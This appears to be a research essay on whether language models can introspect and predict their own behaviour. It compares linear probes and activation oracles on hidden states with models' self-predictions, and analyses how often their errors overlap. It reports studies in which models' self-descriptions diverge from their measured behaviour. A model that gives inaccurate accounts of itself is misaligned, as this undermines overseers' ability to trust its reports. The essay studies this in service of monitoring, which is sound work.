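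In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector for a concept, such as "dust", to a Claude model's hidden states and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it reported no injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models and added trials that left the hidden states alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could detect injections, but they often labelled the prompted obsessions as injections. They couldn't tell the two apart even when "prompt manipulation" was one of the possible answers. These models may only have been detecting that something was unusual. Claude might do better, but Singh and colleagues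 had no way to test it.

They would be more convinced by a signal that responded to many kinds of abnormal processing, that the model used to hedge or correct its answers, and that researchers could separate from the cue that triggers it. They want evidence of a monitoring process separate from the process it monitors, which is almost the opposite of what Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau look for. If a model used exactly the same parts to choose and to report, its report would be well grounded, but there would be no sign of a separate monitor. A model could meet both standards if a monitor took the decision's output as its input, and the overlap would then be partial.

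Lindsey attributes the self-prediction results to each model's access to its own learned abstractions, which doesn't require a model to monitor its decision or rerun it. For example, one model may class lock-picking with hobbies and another with burglary. A model will probably use the same class when it replies and when someone asks what it would reply, which gives it an advantage over the other model in predicting its own reply. Lindsey calls this self-modelling and would reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

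Self-modelling can also use mechanisms separate from those that produce the behaviour. Lindsey cites a case study of a model in which the mechanism for recognising whether it knows about a person or thing seemed to be separate from the one that retrieves the facts. Such a model could recognise a name and so predict that it will answer a question, then fail to retrieve the answer.

### What a probe could reveal

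Probes could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers would train a probe to forecast refusals from the hidden states of object-level prompts, then apply it unchanged to the hidden states from the self-prediction question. If the model reruns the decision, the same pattern should appear there and the probe should work, but the pattern need not appear if the model recalls a description of itself. Shared abstractions could also make the probe work, because a probe that had learned to detect "burglary" would work in both places even if the model had not worked out a reply.

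Prompts on which the model's forecast is wrong would be the most useful for telling whether it reruns the decision or recalls a fact. If the model predicts that it would refuse but then complies, a faulty rerun should make the probe indicate refusal during the self-prediction run and compliance on the original prompt. Recalling a fact gives no reason to expect this difference.

A probe's success on the self-prediction question would prove little on its own, because the question usually quotes the request. Martorell and Bianchi cite work showing that probes for emotion respond to the emotions of any character in a text, not only the model's. A refusal probe might similarly respond to any text that contains a dangerous request. One control would be to quote the same request but ask how many words it has, and another would be to ask what a different assistant would do. The probe should do better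 on the self-prediction question than on either control.

If the old probe fails on the self-prediction runs, that could also be misleading, because probes often lose accuracy when the format of the text changes, as Chrabąszcz and colleagues found. Training a new probe on those runs would help. If the new probe forecast the model's behaviour and the old one didn't, the information would be present in a different form.

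A model can plausibly use hidden states from earlier in a conversation when it reports on itself. Lindsey put an unlikely word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident, but was more likely to say it had meant it if Lindsey had added the "bread" vector to the hidden states before the reply. Adding the vector afterwards did not have this effect. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a similar experiment in five domains. When the researchers replaced stored information from earlier in the conversation with information that matched the inserted text, the probability that the model called the text inserted fell from between 0.56 and 0.99, depending on the domain, to below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 in the fifth. In both experiments the reply was already in the conversation, but a model predicting its own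 behaviour in a fresh conversation has no earlier decision to use and would have to compute one.

A literature search found no study that applied a probe trained on object-level prompts to the self-prediction question. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau come closest, but they compare the contributions of adapter weights rather than train probes on hidden states. Their models would suit the test well, because the report prompt shows the same kind of pair as the decision prompt and tells the model not to give its choice. Researchers could train a probe to forecast "A" or "B" from the decision prompts and apply it to the report prompts. If the probe worked in the faithful models but not in the unfaithful ones, the faithful models would probably be making the choice before describing it. If it failed in both but a second probe could recover the character's weights, the faithful models would more likely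 be reading their stored preferences without making the choice.

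## Whether the two forecasters fail on the same prompts

An operator with access to a model's weights can use both a probe and self-prediction. Using both helps if one tends to be right where the other is wrong, but their overall accuracies can't show whether this happens. Suppose a probe is right on 90 of 100 prompts and the model's self-prediction is right on 80. Each prompt falls into one of four groups: both are right, only the probe is right, only the self-prediction is right, or both are wrong.

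| | Self-prediction right | Self-prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | Both right | Probe only |
| **Probe wrong** | Model only | Both wrong |

The probe's 90% accuracy and the model's 80% don't determine how many errors the two share. The probe's 10 errors could all be among the model's 20, in which case self-prediction would never be right where the probe is wrong. Or the two could have no errors in common, and at least one forecast would be right on every prompt.

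If the errors are independent, the expected share of prompts on which both forecasters are wrong lies between these extremes and equals the product of the two error rates, here 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. The forecasters tend to fail on the same prompts if the actual share is higher than this, and on different ones if it is lower.

### A comparison with all four groups

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, report enough data to fill in this table for a set of probes and a model's stated answers. They gave each request three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. For example, a request to work out a tip and add the total to an expense report needs arithmetic and changes a record, but needs no outside information.

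Researchers trained a linear probe for each of three labels on 1,600 requests, using Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states at the last token of the prompt. They also gave Llama the label definitions and four worked examples, and asked it for the same labels. On 920 test requests, the probes got all three labels right 94.0% of the time, and Llama's stated answers did so 68.0% of the time. Only the probes were right on 29.6% of requests, and only Llama's stated answers were right on 3.6%.

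By subtraction, both forecasters were right on 64.4% of prompts (94.0 − 29.6) and both were wrong on about 2.4%. The corresponding counts are as follows.

| | Stated answer right | Stated answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probes right** | 593 | 272 | 865 |
| **Probes wrong** | 33 | 22 | 55 |
| **Total** | 626 | 294 | 920 |

If their errors were independent, both forecasters would have been wrong on about 18 requests (6.0% × 32.0% = 1.9%). They were both wrong on 22, but independent errors would overlap at least that much about 12% of the time, so the small excess could be due to chance. Even on those 22 requests, the forecasters may have made different mistakes, with the probes getting one label wrong and the stated answer another.

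The stated answers did worst on whether a request needs outside information. They were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 97.3% for the probe. On whether a request changes something, the two were almost equally accurate. One possible reason for the gap is that the definitions are unusual. For example, anything the model can answer from memory counts as needing no outside information. The probe had 1,600 examples from which to learn this definition, while the model had four. A classifier trained on the same 1,600 examples, using only the words and characters of the requests, also beat the stated answers, scoring 86.0%. Much of the probes' lead may therefore come from the labelled examples they were trained on. Choo and colleagues point out that other prompts or further training might get better answers from the models.

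### Choosing between the forecasts

An ideal chooser that always picked the right answer when one of the two was right would fail only on the 22 shared errors. It would reach 97.6%, or 3.6 points more than the probes alone. (Choosing separately for each label could do slightly better, if some of the 22 combine a mistake on one label with a mistake on another.)

In practice, whoever chooses between the two forecasts doesn't know which is right. The probes were right on 272 of the 305 requests where exactly one forecast was right, so the best simple rule is to trust the probes every time. A more selective rule would have to switch to the model's stated answer on the other 33 without also switching on too many of the 272. Suppose it switches on 60% of the 33 and, by mistake, on 10% of the 272. It gains 20 correct forecasts and loses 27, so its accuracy falls to 93.3%.

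Disagreement between the forecasters could still help find errors. If an operator sent a human reviewer every request on which the two disagreed, the reviewer would see about a third of the requests and at least 33 of the probes' 55 errors, compared with about 18 in a random third. But the probes' own confidence might identify their errors just as well, without asking the model for a prediction.

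The stated answers might be more useful on harder requests. Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that mentions a "Current Stock" list but already gives the figure it asks for. The probes' accuracy fell to 60.5% on these, although the best text-only classifier reached only 38.6%. The probes made 87 errors on this set, so testing the model's stated answers on it would show much more clearly whether both fail on the same requests, but the comparison with stated answers covers only the main test.

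### What a request needs and what the model will do

*Structured but Silent* labels requests by what they require, not by what Llama will do with them, and a model can fail to use a tool it needs or use one it doesn't. The probes' 94.0% is therefore not a forecasting accuracy, and the stated answers are not self-predictions. The small overlap in errors shows that a probe and a model's answers can be wrong on mostly different prompts, but this may not hold for forecasts of behaviour.

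A probe that detects whether a request needs a tool does not necessarily predict whether the model will call one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that probes could detect the need for a tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models, even though the models sometimes failed to act on that information. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained a separate probe to forecast whether the model would actually call a tool. Its score was at least 0.4 at many layers and token positions, on a correlation scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing this probe with self-prediction would require asking the same models whether they would call a tool.

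### Predicting the details of a story

One study that does forecast behaviour compares self-prediction with activation oracles instead of linear probes. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes an activation oracle as a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. It is usually a fine-tuned copy of that model. Researchers put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, add the other model's hidden states to the oracle's own at those positions, and ask a question in ordinary language. The oracle never sees the text the other model read. Unlike a linear probe, it can answer questions it has no labelled examples for, but it can also guess from its general knowledge.

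Bai, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as a request for a story about a lighthouse keeper. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each had one fixed story per prompt. GPT 5.4 mini then wrote questions about the stories, including their length, the characters' names and details such as whether the lighthouse was old. Both the models and activation oracles reading their hidden states had to predict the answers. This is ongoing work, published as a blog post, so the results may change.

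Training on the task improved both methods only slightly. The trained oracle did about as well as trained self-prediction for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and worse for Qwen 3 8B, so the hidden states added little or nothing. An untrained copy of the model also answered a fair number of questions when given the hidden states, although it had never learned to read them. Both it and the trained oracles may have relied on what usually happens in stories.

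Activation probes and self-prediction each correctly predicted some details that the other missed. Training both on the story task increased the number they both got right, but this doesn't show that their errors became more alike. When two forecasters improve, they are both right more often even if their errors are unrelated. If each goes from 50% to 60% accuracy with independent errors, the share both get right rises from 25% to 36%. Training self-prediction twice from different random starting points would be a useful control, since those two versions would also disagree on some questions.

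Another reason not to treat the oracle as an independent check is that it may recover the original text from the hidden states and answer from that, as Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues warn in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), using an earlier method that also trains a model to answer questions about hidden states. On factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, the method averaged 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, the same score the model got by simply reading the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as good on most of the tasks. An oracle that works this way would be making its own prediction from the prompt, much as the self-predicting model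 does.

A better oracle might find more in the hidden states. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was right 6% of the time when reading hidden states from the middle layer and 41% of the time when reading them from three quarters of the way through the model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also distinguishes what the hidden states contain from what an oracle can put into words.

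Bai and colleagues also tested a third method, natural language autoencoders, which describe hidden states in words that another model must be able to turn back into those states. About 61% of the predictions that a judge model extracted from these descriptions were true of the story. But the descriptions gave no information on more than 95% of the original questions, so they couldn't correct the other methods' errors on those questions. On new questions built from the autoencoders' predictions, trained self-prediction was right 47.7% of the time and the trained oracle 27.3%, so the near-tie between them depends on which details the questions cover.

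### Errors the two are likely to share

When a model's behaviour varies between runs, even perfect forecasters will share errors. Suppose a model behaves consistently on half of the prompts and refuses each of the others at random 70% of the time. Two perfect forecasters would both predict refusal for the second half, and in a single run both would be wrong on 30% of those prompts. Each would have an error rate of 15% across all prompts, and they would be wrong together on the same 15%, compared with 2.25% if their errors were independent. Neither forecaster has a flaw that the other could correct. Some of the requests that Gondil's models refused inconsistently may be like this. Scoring the forecasts against refusal rates instead of single runs would remove these errors.

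Decisions made late in a reply, perhaps including the verdict of a film review, have a similar effect. But some failures on long replies have a different cause. For one reasoning model, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that a linear probe forecast success with an AUROC of 0.64, while a small neural network reading the same hidden states reached 0.76. The linear probe therefore missed information in the hidden states that self-prediction might not miss.

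A probe and a model's self-prediction can also fail together because they rely on the same misleading cue. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) studied answers where four models were confidently wrong about their own correctness. Lu took the direction in the hidden states that separates right answers from wrong ones in one subject, either maths or films, and applied it to the other. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87. The labels used to find the direction contained nothing about the model's opinion, but the model usually believes right answers, so the direction seems to have captured that belief.

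Lu takes hidden states from the end of a finished answer, so this isn't forecasting. But a probe for refusals could make the same mistake. If the probe learns to detect whether the model represents a request as dangerous, and the model's self-prediction depends on the same representation, both will wrongly forecast refusal when the model answers a dangerous-sounding request.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found that neither a linear probe nor a model's stated confidence was informative about whether the model's final answer would be wrong. They inserted a wrong intermediate answer into multi-step arithmetic problems. In all five models they tested, the probe detected the wrong step with an AUROC above 0.98, but its score was close to useless for predicting a wrong final answer. The models' stated confidence clustered at two values with similar error rates.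 The probe had learned to detect the inserted mistake rather than a wrong final answer, so a probe trained on final answers might do better.

### Errors that are likely to be separate

A probe can fail on unfamiliar prompts because the patterns it learned no longer predict the outcome, as happened when Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried their probes on a new dataset. The model's self-prediction doesn't depend on the probe's training data, so there is no reason to expect it to fail on the same prompts. Activation oracles have their own faults. When Bai and colleagues asked one whether a conversation was an evaluation, it cited the "structured format" and the mention of a layer. Both came from the placeholder text that held the hidden states, and the model itself never saw that text.

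Self-prediction can fail where a probe does not if the model has a biased picture of itself. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour. Human raters and an automated judge largely agreed on which models were more guarded (a correlation of 0.63), but the models' self-ratings correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings. Self-rated verbosity was also a poor guide to how many words a model wrote. There is no reason to expect a probe trained on measured behaviour to share these errors.

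When a model predicts refusal too often, adding a probe to its self-prediction looks more useful than it may be. The probe will be right on many of the model's false alarms, but a corrected cut-off for self-prediction could remove those without a probe. It would be better to correct the cut-off first and then count the errors that remain.

### Agreement on individual prompts

A literature search found no study that reports how often a linear probe and a model's self-prediction are right or wrong about the same instances of its behaviour. In the closest study, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) had five Qwen2.5 models answer each of a set of factual and maths questions ten times. Before each model answered, a linear probe forecast whether its ten answers would differ in meaning more than was typical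 for that model and type of question. The models also stated how confident they were of being right.

The probe's forecasts and the stated confidence were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.086. They had different targets, consistency and correctness, and a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. But the stated confidence was also very unstable. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing when wrong answers lost points. The correlations between these versions were only −0.07 to 0.25. A measure that correlates so weakly with other versions of itself can't correlate strongly with a probe, so the low correlation doesn't show that the two contain different information. The instability also makes stated confidence a poor basis for choosing between forecasts.

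Martorell and Bianchi found a similar mismatch when models rated their own states over ten turns of conversation. The ratings changed significantly between the first and last turns in 26 of 32 combinations of model and state, but they generally did not drift with the probe's scores.

Agreement can also look much stronger than it is. When Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated the signals separately for each model and type of question, the pooled correlation rose from 0.086 to 0.83, mostly because some combinations were harder than others. Differences in difficulty can also inflate error overlap. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and two forecasters are each wrong on 5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, with independent errors within each group. Both will be wrong on 8.1% of all prompts, but the product of their overall error rates is only 5.1%, so their errors would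 seem related. In a test of refusals, researchers would therefore have to compare the overlap with chance separately at each level of harm.
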